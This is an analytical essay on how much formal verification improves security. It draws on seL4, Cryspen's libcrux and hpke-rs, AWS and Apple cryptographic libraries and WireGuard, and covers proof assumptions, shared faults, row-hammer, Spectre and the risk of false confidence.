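The redesigned service has a similar structure, because a malicious file must defeat both the parser and the kernel. The parser is the complex channel and the kernel is the possibly perfect one. A proof is good evidence that p_B is small, but it doesn't make p_B zero. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof, because the specification may be wrong. They consider values between 0.0001 and 0.01 credible, and chose the highest, 0.01, for their example because nobody had experience estimating such probabilities.

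Assessors don't know the true values of p_A and p_B, and their beliefs about the two may be connected. Seeing the complex channel fail in testing, for example, could make them doubt that anyone understood the requirements for either channel. Littlewood and Rushby describe a rule from Littlewood and Povyakalo that works even then, in which the assessor multiplies the claims and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% sure that p_B is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% sure that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million.

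### When the attacker chooses the inputs

p_A applies to demands selected at random from those the system meets in normal operation. If 0.1% of ordinary files make the parser misbehave, an attacker will look for one and submit it. Once the attacker has found one, the probability that the parser fails is close to 1, and the bound rises from 0.00001 to about 1 × 0.01, or 1%.

That is 1,000 times worse, but the remaining 1% is valuable because it doesn't rise with repeated attempts. Suppose the kernel were an ordinary layer with a 1% chance of failing at each attempt, independently of the parser's 0.1%. An attacker who made 100,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. If 1% is instead the chance that the kernel has any exploitable weakness at all, the attacker's chance of success is at most 1%, however many files they submit and however carefully they choose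 them. This is the best probabilistic argument for putting a proven component on every route, and it holds even if the parser doesn't work.

The 1% is hard to justify. An assessor considering only accidents can ignore a weakness that ordinary operation will almost never trigger, but an attacker may trigger it on purpose. For example, memory cells seldom flip by themselves in the exact pattern that would break a kernel's isolation, whereas someone using row-hammer tries to produce such a pattern. On a machine known to be vulnerable, p_B is 1 and the bound is useless.

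Murray and van Oorschot write that perfection in security means that the proof's model and assumptions match the behaviour of potential attackers as well as that of the system. They doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of such a match without a lot of data to check the estimate against.

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) defends using probability to reason about deliberate attacks. An attacker may know exactly what they are doing, but the system's owner doesn't know who will attack, when, or with what knowledge. Probability is a way to reason about that uncertainty, even when the numbers are only educated guesses. The paper accepts one important difference between attacks and accidents, which is that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The time to the first successful intrusion is therefore a more useful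 measure than an average failure rate.

Both positions seem partly right. A figure of exactly 1% for the kernel would be hard to defend. But you can compare a layer that might be perfect with one that certainly isn't without an exact figure, because repeated attempts will eventually defeat an ordinary layer whatever its failure rate.

### Shared assumptions

Independence between layers can also fail because both depend on the same thing. Littlewood and Rushby add a term for this. If C is the probability of a fault common to both channels, and one assumes that such a fault always defeats the system, the bound becomes

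C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which brings the total in their example to about 0.00002. If engineers then improve both channels until p_A and p_B are 0.0001 each, the product falls a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.00000001, but the total only halves because C hasn't changed. After that, a better proof of one channel barely lowers the total, and engineers can reduce it much further only by working on what the channels share.

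An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows how a backup can depend on the system it backs up. Two engines lost power on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one that appeared healthier sent the commands. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the device's low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one conceptual mistake about how to judge whether a control computer was healthy.

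Two proven components can share a mistake in the same way. Suppose the program that holds the secret key also has a proof, and an attacker must defeat both the program and the kernel. If each has a 1% chance of being imperfect and the two are independent, the chance that both are imperfect is 0.01%. But both proofs may assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it. If the chance that this assumption is false makes up half of each component's 1%, the chance that both are imperfect is about 0.5%, which is 50 times higher. A shared mistake also makes the route model overstate the attacker's cost. Two proven layers that each cost 150 to defeat add up to 300, but if one row-hammer technique defeats both, the real cost is closer to 150.

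Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, find a similar limit in a motor controller that sends its signals over three encrypted channels and acts on the majority. An attacker needs the keys to two channels to forge a command. Giving each channel a different key can make the attacker's search much longer, but it doesn't compensate for a serious weakness in the encryption that all three use.

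They also point out that extra channels can help an attacker who only wants to read the signals, because that attacker needs just one key and every added channel is another place to listen. Similarly, a second server that keeps a copy of the example service's key makes the service more reliable but gives a thief another place to steal the key. If that server runs an unproven kernel, it may be the easiest route.

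Littlewood and Strigini note that each layer would ideally stop exactly the attacks that get past the others, so that no attack defeats them all, which is better than having independent layers. They recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to penetrate the rest. The threats most likely to get past a proven kernel are those its proof assumes away, such as row-hammer and timing attacks. Memory that resists row-hammer would therefore complement the kernel better than a second proof that relies on the same memory.

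## The view that a proof leaves fewer things to watch

Defenders can only choose memory that resists row-hammer attacks if they know that the kernel's proof assumes such attacks don't happen. On the third view, the main benefit of a proof is that defenders know where an attack on the proven component could still come from and can spend their time there, whether or not the attacker's costs have gone up.

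This view dates from 2009, when the seL4 team had just finished its first proof. In *Correct OS kernel?*, Klein told an audience outside the verification field that the proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation", which leaves both attackers and defenders to look at the remaining parts. Herley and van Oorschot, whom Murray and van Oorschot quote, say a formal guarantee "concentrates" doubt on its assumptions.

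The project's bug counts suggest how much searching this saves. After some initial debugging, the team used the kernel for student projects for over six months, moved it to a second processor architecture and ran an automatic bug-finding tool on it. These methods found 16 bugs, and the kernel then ran fine for everything the students wanted. The proof uncovered another 144 in the C code, nine times as many. Most were typos and similar slips, but nearly all could crash the kernel or create a security hole.

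A lot remained on the list in 2009, including the hardware and a compiler far longer than the code the proof covered. But anyone who runs an unproven kernel also has to trust a compiler and hardware, so the fair comparison is between the kernel code the proof took off the list and what it added. It added a specification, some formal models and a proof checker. Heiser and his co-authors on the original proof put the top-level specification at 4,900 lines, against 8,700 lines of C. For someone who reads every line, that cuts the reading by less than half, although Klein says a specification is much easier to test than code.

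A proof can also add something to watch in the system itself. The seL4 developers introduced a new scheduler so they could prove that separate partitions don't leak information through storage. Murray and van Oorschot note that this scheduler might create timing channels, which the proof doesn't cover.

The proof leaves fewer things to watch only in the proven component, not in the rest of the example service. Attackers can also read the list of assumptions, which makes their search easier, so the owner benefits from the list only by checking the assumptions before an attacker does.

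### Attack surface and trusted computing base

This benefit is different from a smaller attack surface. Manadhata and Wing describe a system's attack surface as the set of ways an adversary can enter it and potentially cause damage. They measure it by the methods an attacker can call, the channels an attacker can connect to and the data items an attacker can reach. Each contributes the ratio of its damage potential to the effort an attacker needs to gain the necessary access rights.

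Suppose the example service has three ways in, with invented scores:

| Way in | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| File upload | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Remote login | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Calls to the kernel | 10 | 5 | 2 |

Proving the kernel correct leaves the total at 7, because programs can still make the same calls to the kernel and it still runs with the same privileges. The proof changes how many bugs can be reached through each entry point, which the measure doesn't count. Turning off the remote login would lower the total to 5 without making the kernel any more trustworthy.

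The proof shrinks the trusted computing base. An owner needs to know both the system's entry points and the proof's assumptions, because a list of entry points can miss attacks that the assumptions reveal. Row-hammer, for example, needs only ordinary access to memory, so nothing in the table above would suggest it.

### Attacks that nobody has to list

A proof can also rule out attacks that its authors never considered. Klein argues that if the proof establishes exactly what the kernel does, and the specification doesn't allow foreign code to run as part of it, then no attacker can inject code into the kernel. A more general version of this argument works with a much weaker specification:

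1. Take any specification that forbids at least one behavior that code running in the component could produce.
2. Suppose an attacker has found a way to inject code of their choice into the component and run it.
3. The attacker could then inject code that produces the forbidden behavior.
4. But the proof shows that no input can lead to that behavior, so the attacker cannot have found such a way.

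The specification for an online service that adds positive numbers might require only positive outputs, not correct sums. Even this specification rules out code injection, because injected code could output zero. Its author doesn't need to know about buffer overflows or return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together pieces of a program's own code. The argument also covers techniques that nobody has invented yet.

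This is an advantage over blocking known attacks one at a time, but the conclusion is narrow. An attacker who could only change one positive answer into another, or who read a secret without affecting the output, would not violate the specification.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise that the machine behaves like the model. Let M be the set of behaviors possible in the model, S the set the specification permits, and R the set the real machine can produce. The proof establishes that M ⊆ S. Successful code injection would put a forbidden behavior in R, but that contradicts the proof only if R ⊆ M, meaning the real machine never does anything the model leaves out.

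Row-hammer breaks this premise. If an attacker flips the right bits in the component's memory, the component may run the attacker's code even though no input in the model could make it do so. Klein accordingly makes his claim conditional on the proof's assumptions. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* sets the same condition and limits its list of excluded errors to verified configurations. Defenders who use this argument therefore don't have to list every injection technique, but they do have to rely on the model.

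### Checking the assumptions

How to check an assumption depends on whether it concerns the operator's choices, the machine or the attacker.

The operator's choices are the easiest to check, because someone can compare the running system with the configuration the proof covers. As of March 2026, Heiser says seL4's proofs apply only to a single processor core and the version for mixing critical and less critical real-time tasks is still unverified. A script could check both conditions before each release. Hardware can enforce other conditions. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, can reuse Linux device drivers because a unit called an IOMMU restricts which parts of memory each device can reach.

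Claims about the machine need tests. *Guarantees in Security* (Marcel Böhme, 2024; not the Böhme of the weakest-link model) describes a tool by Domas that exhaustively searched for the instructions that x86 processors actually carry out. The tool found previously unknown instructions and critical hardware glitches. An owner worried about row-hammer can attack their own memory chips and look for flipped bits. A clean result covers only the access patterns they tried, so it makes sense to keep monitoring after deployment. For example, error-correcting memory can report the flips it corrects, and a sudden increase would be a warning. But such a monitor detects only the events that someone has set it up to detect.

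Assumptions about attackers are harder to check, because the owner can't inspect an unknown attacker's abilities. One option is a red team, a group that attacks the system with its owner's permission. In 2021 DARPA, a US military research agency, invited people at the DEF CON hacking conference to take over a drone that ran seL4. Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system. This is mildly reassuring, but visitors to a conference have less time and less to gain than a government that wants to hijack military drones.

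Testers can do better by starting from a proof's assumptions. Marcel Böhme describes a study in which Bognar and colleagues examined two designs for isolating sensitive code, both with security proofs. They identified nine assumptions, such as that all components use the same key size, and showed how to exploit every one. This supports Klein's advice about where to look, but it also suggests that nobody had looked carefully enough before. Murray and van Oorschot say that few people outside certification labs have an incentive to track and check assumptions, so this work may not get done even when the list is easy to watch.

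### The load-exclusive channel

One episode in the seL4 project shows the approach working, though not quite as expected. In November 2012, the team finished its information-flow proof for separate partitions after 3.5 person-years of work. The team warned in its paper that the proof could miss a channel that used hardware state the kernel never reads. For example, someone might move seL4 to a new processor with extra registers and forget to clear them when switching partitions.

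Within a month of the team writing this, Anna Lyons found a channel of that kind on ARMv6, the processor architecture for which the team had already verified seL4.

ARM processors have two instructions that help programs update shared memory safely. Load-exclusive reads a location and sets a marker inside the processor, and store-exclusive writes only if the marker is still set. The kernel didn't clear this marker when it switched from one program to another. A program could therefore pass one bit of information to the next by setting the marker or leaving it clear, and the next program could read that bit by attempting a store and seeing whether it worked. The kernel was supposed to keep these programs apart. The proof didn't cover this because the team left the marker out of its hardware model, since the kernel never uses it.

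Within months, the team began a proof to find out whether the kernel left any other state unhandled. They used Fox and Myreen's model of the whole ARM instruction set, which includes state that programs can see even if the kernel doesn't handle it. A proof that no data leaks in such a model has to account for every piece of that state. Murray and van Oorschot think a manual audit might well have found any other unhandled state, but they think the proof gave more confidence that nobody had missed any. The team had finished the proof by 2018 but had not published it.

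The written limit described the right kind of fault, and the team could then search systematically for other faults like it. But they had pictured the fault in a future port, when it was already in the system they had just verified. Murray and van Oorschot don't say whether the warning led Lyons to the channel. The follow-up search was limited to the instruction-set model, which leaves out how long instructions take.

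### Assumptions buried in the model

Some assumptions are not on any list because they are implicit in the model's definitions. The model of ARM processors used in Khakpour and colleagues' isolation proof is about 7,000 lines long, including comments. It is nearly as long as the C code that Klein's proof removed from the things to watch, and it is written in the language of a proof tool.

Murray and van Oorschot found a mismatch between the model and ARM's manual by close reading. The manual describes the results of some instructions as "UNKNOWN", meaning that they can vary from one moment to the next. The model instead gives all of them the same fixed but unknown value. One could use it to prove that a particular instruction always returns the same UNKNOWN result, which is false on real chips. They doubt that the mismatch matters for Khakpour's proof, because the manual also says that such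 results must not reveal information a program couldn't get otherwise. An error in a model can therefore invalidate one theorem without affecting another, so a reader has to check the model against the particular property being proved.

Theorems are hard to read too. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in formal verification, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

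A defender of the third view can reply that people can share this work. A week is short compared with the 11 person-years the proof took, and Pierce's students didn't have to start from scratch. Groups can also reuse models. Khakpour's group and the seL4 team both built on Fox and Myreen's model, so when one group finds an error in it, the other benefits. But most people who use a verified product can't do this reading and have to take an expert's word for it.

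Someone who relies on fuzzing (testing with random inputs) instead of a proof has to assume that the program will never reach a state in use that it didn't reach in testing. Murray and van Oorschot consider the chance that this assumption holds vanishingly small for any non-trivial program. According to Böhme, years of fuzzing Suricata, a tool that detects network intrusions, missed a one-line division-by-zero bug that a careful manual audit later found. A proof's assumptions may be harder to read, but it is possible for all of them to be true.

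### Spectre and the limits of a list

Nobody can monitor for an attack that nobody has imagined. Before Spectre became public, few people would have thought to ask whether code that a processor runs speculatively could reveal a secret. Marcel Böhme uses Spectre as his example of an "unknown unknown". On his account, it broke seL4's confidentiality guarantee, and people learned only afterwards that the kernel also had to keep its timing independent of secrets.

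Spectre leaks information through timing channels, which the seL4 proof explicitly excluded. The seL4 team hadn't foreseen the mechanism, but they had warned about this category of leak. An owner who took the warning seriously could have put programs that must not share secrets on separate machines. Those programs would then have been safe from Spectre attacks on each other, even if the owner had never heard of Spectre.

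The warning was less useful to an owner who needed both programs on one machine. "Timing" is one entry on the list, but it covers an open-ended set of mechanisms. Marcel Böhme points out that one could forbid the processor from speculatively running branches that depend on a secret, which addresses Spectre, and require that the number of cache hits not depend on a secret, which addresses Meltdown, a related attack. Other optimizations in present and future processors would need their own rules, so even a short list can leave an owner with a lot to watch.

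### When one assumption is false

A theorem with assumptions A₁ to Aₙ guarantees its property only if all of them are true. Murray and van Oorschot call this form of assurance brittle because a single false assumption removes the guarantee.

The more assumptions a proof has, the less likely it is that all of them are true. Suppose a proof has 20 independent assumptions and each has a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If one of them has only a 70% chance, the figure drops to 58%. Checking that assumption until it also reaches 99% would restore the figure to 82%, while making one of the others certain would barely raise it above 58%. This is a good argument for concentrating on the doubtful assumptions, provided that someone can identify them.

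These percentages are lower bounds on the chance that the property holds, since it may hold even when the theorem doesn't apply. For example, a mistake in the startup code may not help an attacker exploit a buffer overflow. If provers published several theorems with fewer assumptions each, an owner who can't meet one condition would still know what holds without it.

A small code change can also break a proof. Heiser and his co-authors report that one new system call took a day to design and build, and less than a person-week to prove. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke facts that the rest of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. If an owner ships such a change before the proof is repaired, the owner again has to watch the changed code and any code whose proof depended on it.

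### Whether a list can be complete

Even an owner who checks every assumption can't be sure that the list is complete. Marcel Böhme makes this argument about the properties that a secure system should have, and it also applies to assumptions. People often recognize that a property is necessary only after someone exploits its absence. In 2018, Google released an Android tool for cropping images. It hid the cropped part but left the data in the file, so someone who cropped a credit card out of a photo might have shared its number anyway. A proof that the tool displayed the right part of the image would not have ruled out this leak, because the missing requirement was about what the file contained.

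Models have the same problem, because an attacker can work below the level of detail that a model describes. Engineers can add a layer to the model, as seL4's engineers did with the instruction set, but the new layer depends on assumptions about the one beneath it.

Marcel Böhme still counts seL4 among the most secure systems ever built, and he proposes treating a finished proof as one step in a loop. Someone attacks the real system. If they succeed, the provers find the missing property, false assumption or faulty tool that allowed the attack. They correct this before changing the system, so that the proof now fails, and then they fix the system and prove it again. Correcting the formal description first should help them find other faults of the same kind, as the seL4 team tried to do after the load-exclusive discovery.

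This loop improves the list over time, but it depends on people who want to find faults and report them. Marcel Böhme notes that a system can appear secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. An owner who hears of no new attacks therefore needs to know how hard anyone has tried. For this reason, Böhme favors bug bounties, in which the owner pays outsiders for each flaw they report. If a company offers $100,000 for a way past its proven kernel and nobody claims it, that is some evidence about attackers who would settle for that amount, but very little about those who expect to earn more by keeping the flaw secret.

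## The view that proofs create false confidence

A list of assumptions helps only if someone reads it. The most sceptical view of proven components is that few people do, and that a proof can leave a system no safer, or even less safe.

Sceptics make three claims: that readers take a qualified guarantee for an absolute one, that teams take less care over the rest of the system, and that engineers introduce weaknesses when they change a system to make a proof possible. There is decent evidence that people overstate what proofs cover, but much less that teams become careless or that engineers make harmful changes.

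### Guarantees that people read as absolute

In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 pages on Google that mention seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable", "hack-proof" or "zero bugs". The project's own explanation of why its proofs don't guarantee this was easy to find, as the second result for "seL4 proofs".

The number of matching pages is weak evidence of what people believe. The search would also match a page that calls seL4 "not unhackable", and nobody knows how many people read these pages or bought something because of them.

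Murray and van Oorschot give reasons to expect people to mistake a proof for a promise of complete security. The words "proof" and "theorem" have long implied complete certainty, and experts use them loosely. One paper on seL4 described its result both as "guarantees" and as "not an iron-clad" statement of security. Sellers also benefit from the confusion, because "formally verified" sets their product apart. Murray and van Oorschot compare a proof's assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy, which people tend to read after a disaster. They also point out that nobody calls a bridge "formally verified", although civil engineers use mathematics in much the same way.

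### Thirteen faults in libcrux and hpke-rs

Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* examines in more detail one group of products from Cryspen, the company where Bhargavan works. Cryspen developed libcrux, a cryptographic library, and hpke-rs, which implements a standard for encrypting messages to someone's public key. An old package listing, preserved in Rust Digger's *libcrux* (2023), describes libcrux, without qualification, as "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library".

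In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux generated different keys from the same seed on two ARM machines. One machine lacked built-in support for SHA-3, a standard hash function, and libcrux's substitute for a missing instruction corrupted the hashes. Cryspen fixed the bug but made no announcement, according to *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software. An outside developer filed the only advisory.

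Kobeissi now counts thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. He sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises. The table gives an example of each.

| Where the failure lies | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructions specific to one kind of processor | The substitute code that corrupted SHA-3 hashes |
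| Code that calls the proven functions | A wrapper that crashed on a damaged message instead of returning an error |
| A specification that omits a practical requirement | Signatures that anyone could convert into a second valid form |
| Code that joins proven parts together | A signature check that tested the previous row's count instead of the current one |
| The specifications and proofs themselves | A rule for multiplying x by y that multiplied x by itself |

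The thirteen faults differ in how much they would help an attacker. Some of the nine in unverified code were serious. One, a mix-up over byte order, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In hpke-rs, a counter that must never repeat could hold only about 4.3 billion values, but the code checked it against a much higher limit. After 4.3 billion messages the counter would silently return to zero, which can expose the messages, though few applications send that many under one key. Another fault reduced a key's randomness from 256 bits to 251, which Symbolic Software itself considers still secure against brute force.

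Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) describes a safety check that could never reject a signature. ML-DSA is a standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers, and a verifier must reject any signature containing a number that is too large. The limit is γ₁ − β, but libcrux used 2γ₁ − β. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, γ₁ is 131,072 and β is 78, so the limit should have been 130,994 but was 262,066. The signature format can't hold a number above 131,072, so no number could exceed the limit libcrux used. An honest signer never produces an oversized number, but a malicious one could produce signatures that libcrux accepts and other software rejects, and computers that have to agree on whether a signature is valid would disagree.

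### Whether anyone found a bug in the verified code

Bhargavan replied for Cryspen on 12 February 2026. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that the known faults were in unverified parts, as they usually had been in his earlier projects. He also listed limits that the old label omitted. Not all of libcrux is verified, and Cryspen tests it on only a few mainstream platforms. Users have to trust the Rust compiler and the verification tools, and there is no guarantee that the compiled program's timing is independent of secrets. He said that testing was as essential for verified libraries as for unverified ones, and that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation that week.

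The same day, Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, published *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. It covers three of the four faults in specifications and proofs, all in ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key. The first is in decompression, which turns a d-bit number y back into a larger number by calculating 3,329 × y / 2ᵈ and rounding. Rounding to the nearest whole number requires adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, the right amount for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1, it therefore decompressed zero to 832 instead of zero. The second fault is a missing conversion step in the specification of encryption. The third is a false supporting statement in a proof, that 12-bit numbers (up to 4,095) fit into a single bit.

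Libcrux's running code did both calculations correctly, and the multiplication rule in the table exists only in the proof files, so Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "verified code" means the program that runs. Calling these four faults vulnerabilities is a stretch, since an attacker couldn't exploit them directly.

The specification errors are still a problem for anyone who relied on the proofs. A correct program can't match a wrong specification, so a complete attempt to prove the match would have failed and exposed the mistake, but nobody had made one. Bhargavan says the team accepts a change only after reverifying all the code, but Symbolic Software found that the build system accepted some modules without checking their proofs. These included modules marked as slow, and nothing in the repository ever switched on the full check for them. Cryspen's status file nevertheless listed the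 module with the false 12-bit statement as verified for correctness. In ML-DSA, the unchecked modules included the top-level code for signing, verifying signatures and generating keys.

This is good evidence that a supplier claimed more than it had proved. It doesn't show how many users believed the claim, or what they would have done differently. It is also a single case, chosen by a critic.

Both sides have a commercial interest. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, offers security services and in May 2026 released a competitor to hpke-rs, citing two of the hpke-rs bugs among its reasons for building it (Symbolic Software, 2026). Cryspen sells verification under the slogan "Formally Verify Your Software". In June 2026 it moved its cryptographic engineering into a separate company, CE Labs, which is why Kobeissi's later texts use that name (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026). Cryspen kept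 the verification tools and has a European grant to build a product from them.

The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software (2026) says that Cryspen closed its four proposed fixes, blocked its account and then copied the fixes without credit. The claim about credit is at least partly wrong, because Cryspen's advisory, reproduced by GCVE (2026), names Kobeissi as the first to report two of the faults. The technical findings are easier to trust than either side's account of the dispute, because anyone can check the code against the published standards.

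### AWS's library and the hax tools

Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) cryptographic library and found the same five types of failure in both projects, but the two teams managed them differently. AWS states that its proofs cover only portions of the library, reruns the proofs automatically on every change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. This counts against the strongest version of the sceptical view, in which proofs mislead people whatever their makers do.

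A team can check every proof and still prove less than it thinks. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, Cryspen's tool for translating Rust programs into F\*, a language for proving properties of programs. The translation can change a program's meaning, treat operations as trusted without describing what they do, or let developers add assumptions without proving them.

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* gives an example of an inserted fact. A developer can write an "assume" statement, which has no effect in the running program but becomes an axiom in the proof. Kobeissi wrote a function that sets a bit of a secret key that it should clear, then added the assumption that the bit is clear. The assumption contradicts the code, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof checker accepted every later claim about the function. In another example, the proof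 library didn't define rotation, an operation the ChaCha20 cipher uses. ChaCha20 rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits, but a weak cipher using 15, 11, 7 and 6 would also have passed.

Kobeissi built five such examples as demonstrations, rather than finding them in a product, and three passed the full proof check. He accepts that hax works as claimed for simple functions with bounded loops, and he told its maintainers about the problems before publishing. One problem could be fixed in one line. Others came from the design of the translation, and for these he suggested the approach used by another tool, Aeneas. Cryspen has since released hax 0.4, which adds a way to produce proofs using Aeneas.

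### Whether teams take less care elsewhere

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risks when they feel better protected, like a driver who speeds up after fitting better brakes. A team with a proven kernel might test its file parser less or stop watching for strange behaviour. The evidence on whether proofs have this effect is anecdotal.

Symbolic Software thinks proofs created false confidence at Cryspen. It argues that careful review would have caught the missing checks in libcrux and hpke-rs, and that the developers prioritized the verifiable core over basic engineering. In the wrapper that crashed on damaged messages, someone had written the correct error handling but left it commented out.

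The location of the faults is only weak evidence that proofs make developers less careful. Suppose a library has 20 bugs, 10 of them in a part that someone then proves correct. If the proof removes those 10, every remaining bug is in unproven code, even though nobody has become less careful. A small team working on a young library might also have made the same mistakes without any proofs. To show risk compensation, someone would have to record how much time teams spend testing and reviewing their unproven code before and after a proof, and compare them with similar teams that prove nothing.

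Verified Garbage (2026) is a better example of the attitude. It describes an experimental library that AI models wrote in assembly language, the hard-to-read instructions closest to the hardware. The developers say they can make the code "arbitrarily sophisticated in pursuit of performance" because verification ensures that it is safe. They are deliberately relying on the proof's protection to write more complex code that runs faster. That may be a sensible trade-off, but if their model of the processor is wrong, a human reviewer is less likely to notice.

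Apple seems to have avoided false confidence when it added proofs to its cryptographic library, which runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. It kept its conventional tests, simulations and independent reviews. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that the proofs exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA, an error that ordinary testing would probably not have caught. Apple says the strongest assurance comes from combining proofs with conventional methods. This is one company's description of its own work, so it shows that a team can avoid false confidence, but not that most teams do.

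Buyers may take less care even if they don't believe in the proof. Murray and van Oorschot suggest that some choose a verified product to limit their liability, reasoning that "no one loses their job" for buying one. Such buyers have little reason to ask whether the proof's assumptions hold.

Carelessness about the unproven parts cancels a proof's benefit if it adds as much expected loss as the proof removes. Suppose the proven part carries 30% of a system's expected loss and the proof removes 90% of that, or 27% of the total. The unproven parts carry the other 70%, so a rise of 27/70, or about 39%, in their risk would cancel the gain. In general, if the proven part carries a share s of the loss and the proof removes a fraction e of it, the break-even rise is s × e / (1 − s).

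| Share of loss in the proven part | Saved by the proof | Rise elsewhere that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 27% | 39% |
| 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 80% | 72% | 360% |

Proving a minor component is riskier because the benefit is small enough that a slight loss of attention elsewhere can cancel it. If a team proves the component that carries most of the risk, it would have to become reckless about the rest of the system to lose the benefit.

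If attackers shift to the unproven parts, a smaller further rise in losses there is enough to cancel the gain from the proof. In the 30% example, suppose this shift adds losses equal to 9% of the original total. The net saving falls to 18% and the unproven parts now account for 79%, so a further rise of 23% in their losses would cancel the gain.

If doubling the testing of a part halves its expected loss, which is only an illustration, cutting testing by 28% would raise the risk by 39%. Under the same rule, a proof could also make the rest of the system safer. If the team had spent 30% of its testing on the proven part and now moves all of that to the rest, the loss there falls from 70% to 49% of the original total, and the system's loss falls to 52%, provided the proven part doesn't need the tests it has lost. Bhargavan presents this as a strength of verification, because testers and reviewers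 can concentrate on the unverified code. A proof could therefore either increase or reduce the care taken elsewhere.

### Changes made for the sake of a proof

Engineers often change a system in order to prove something about it. They may rewrite code or restrict how people can use it. Murray and van Oorschot describe the possible results with three sets:

- **P** contains the code changes and operating restrictions that the proof needs.
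- **A** contains the code changes and operating restrictions that stop real attacks in the place where the system runs.
- **V** is the part of P that introduces new vulnerabilities outside the proof's model.

Murray and van Oorschot suspect that most researchers picture the ideal case, in which P and A are the same and V is empty. Apple's repair of the missing ML-DSA step belongs to P because the proof needed it, and also to A if an attacker could have exploited the fault. A change in P but not in A reduces speed or removes features without stopping any attack. A change in A but not in P would stop an attack that the proof's model leaves out, such as one based on timing, so the prover has no reason to make it. In the worst case P and A don't overlap at all, and users lose speed or features without gaining any protection.

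P and A depend on who is using the system. seL4's information-flow proof requires device interrupts to be turned off, which makes sense if programs might use interrupts to leak secrets on purpose. If trusted people wrote all the programs and the owner only worries about accidental leaks through memory, the restriction is in P but arguably not in A.

Murray and van Oorschot's example for V is seL4's partition scheduler, which may have timing channels. They don't report an attack that used one. V needn't be separate from A. For example, a change that fixes a buffer overflow could open a timing channel.

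Dowling and Paterson's security proof for WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted network connections, covers a modified version of the protocol. They wanted to analyse its key exchange separately from its data transfer, using standard methods, so they added a message and proved that version secure. With the extra message, WireGuard can no longer set up a connection in one round trip. They concluded that the original either cannot be proven secure under the standard definition or is vulnerable to a form of key recovery, but the proof doesn't settle which. Nobody had deployed the modified version, so anyone who hears that "WireGuard has a security proof" and uses the ordinary version is relying on a proof about a different protocol.

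In November 2025 a developer restructured an ML-DSA signature check in libcrux to avoid a bug in Eurydice, a tool that translates Rust into C. The tool thus affected the code, though the change was not strictly made for a proof. The new version lacked a required test on the last row of data. Symbolic Software says the rewrite made the test's absence harder to notice, but concedes that the earlier version may have lacked it too.

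Proof work could plausibly weaken a system, but none of these examples includes a confirmed attack that a proof-driven change made possible. Murray and van Oorschot offer the sets as thought experiments and say that nobody knows how large they are or how much they overlap. They don't dispute that proofs have uncovered many flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in a security protocol for decades.

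### Documented boundaries, regular proof runs and narrow claims

Most of the proposed remedies deal with overstatement. Kobeissi recommends that projects publish a machine-readable list of which modules, properties and platforms their proofs cover. According to Red Sky Alliance, he also gives outsiders a four-step check that needs only a text editor and command-line tools:

1. Find the code that the project excludes from verification or accepts without proof.
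2. Compare the specifications with the published standards, especially constants and required steps.
3. Confirm that the proof checker actually runs on each proof.
4. Compare the public claims with the settings in the build files.

Rerunning every proof at every build would probably have exposed three of the four faults in libcrux's specifications and proofs. Two were specifications that disagreed with the running code, and the third was the false statement about 12-bit numbers. The faulty multiplication rule would have gone undetected, because the proof checker accepted the statements about it as axioms. Someone has to check axioms like these against the processor's manual or a real chip. If full runs take too long, Kobeissi proposes that the build flag slow proofs instead of skipping them.

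Even ambitious projects can make narrow claims. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's software. It adds in the same sentence that the proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that must still be trusted, and in the next sentence it names the security properties the proofs cover.

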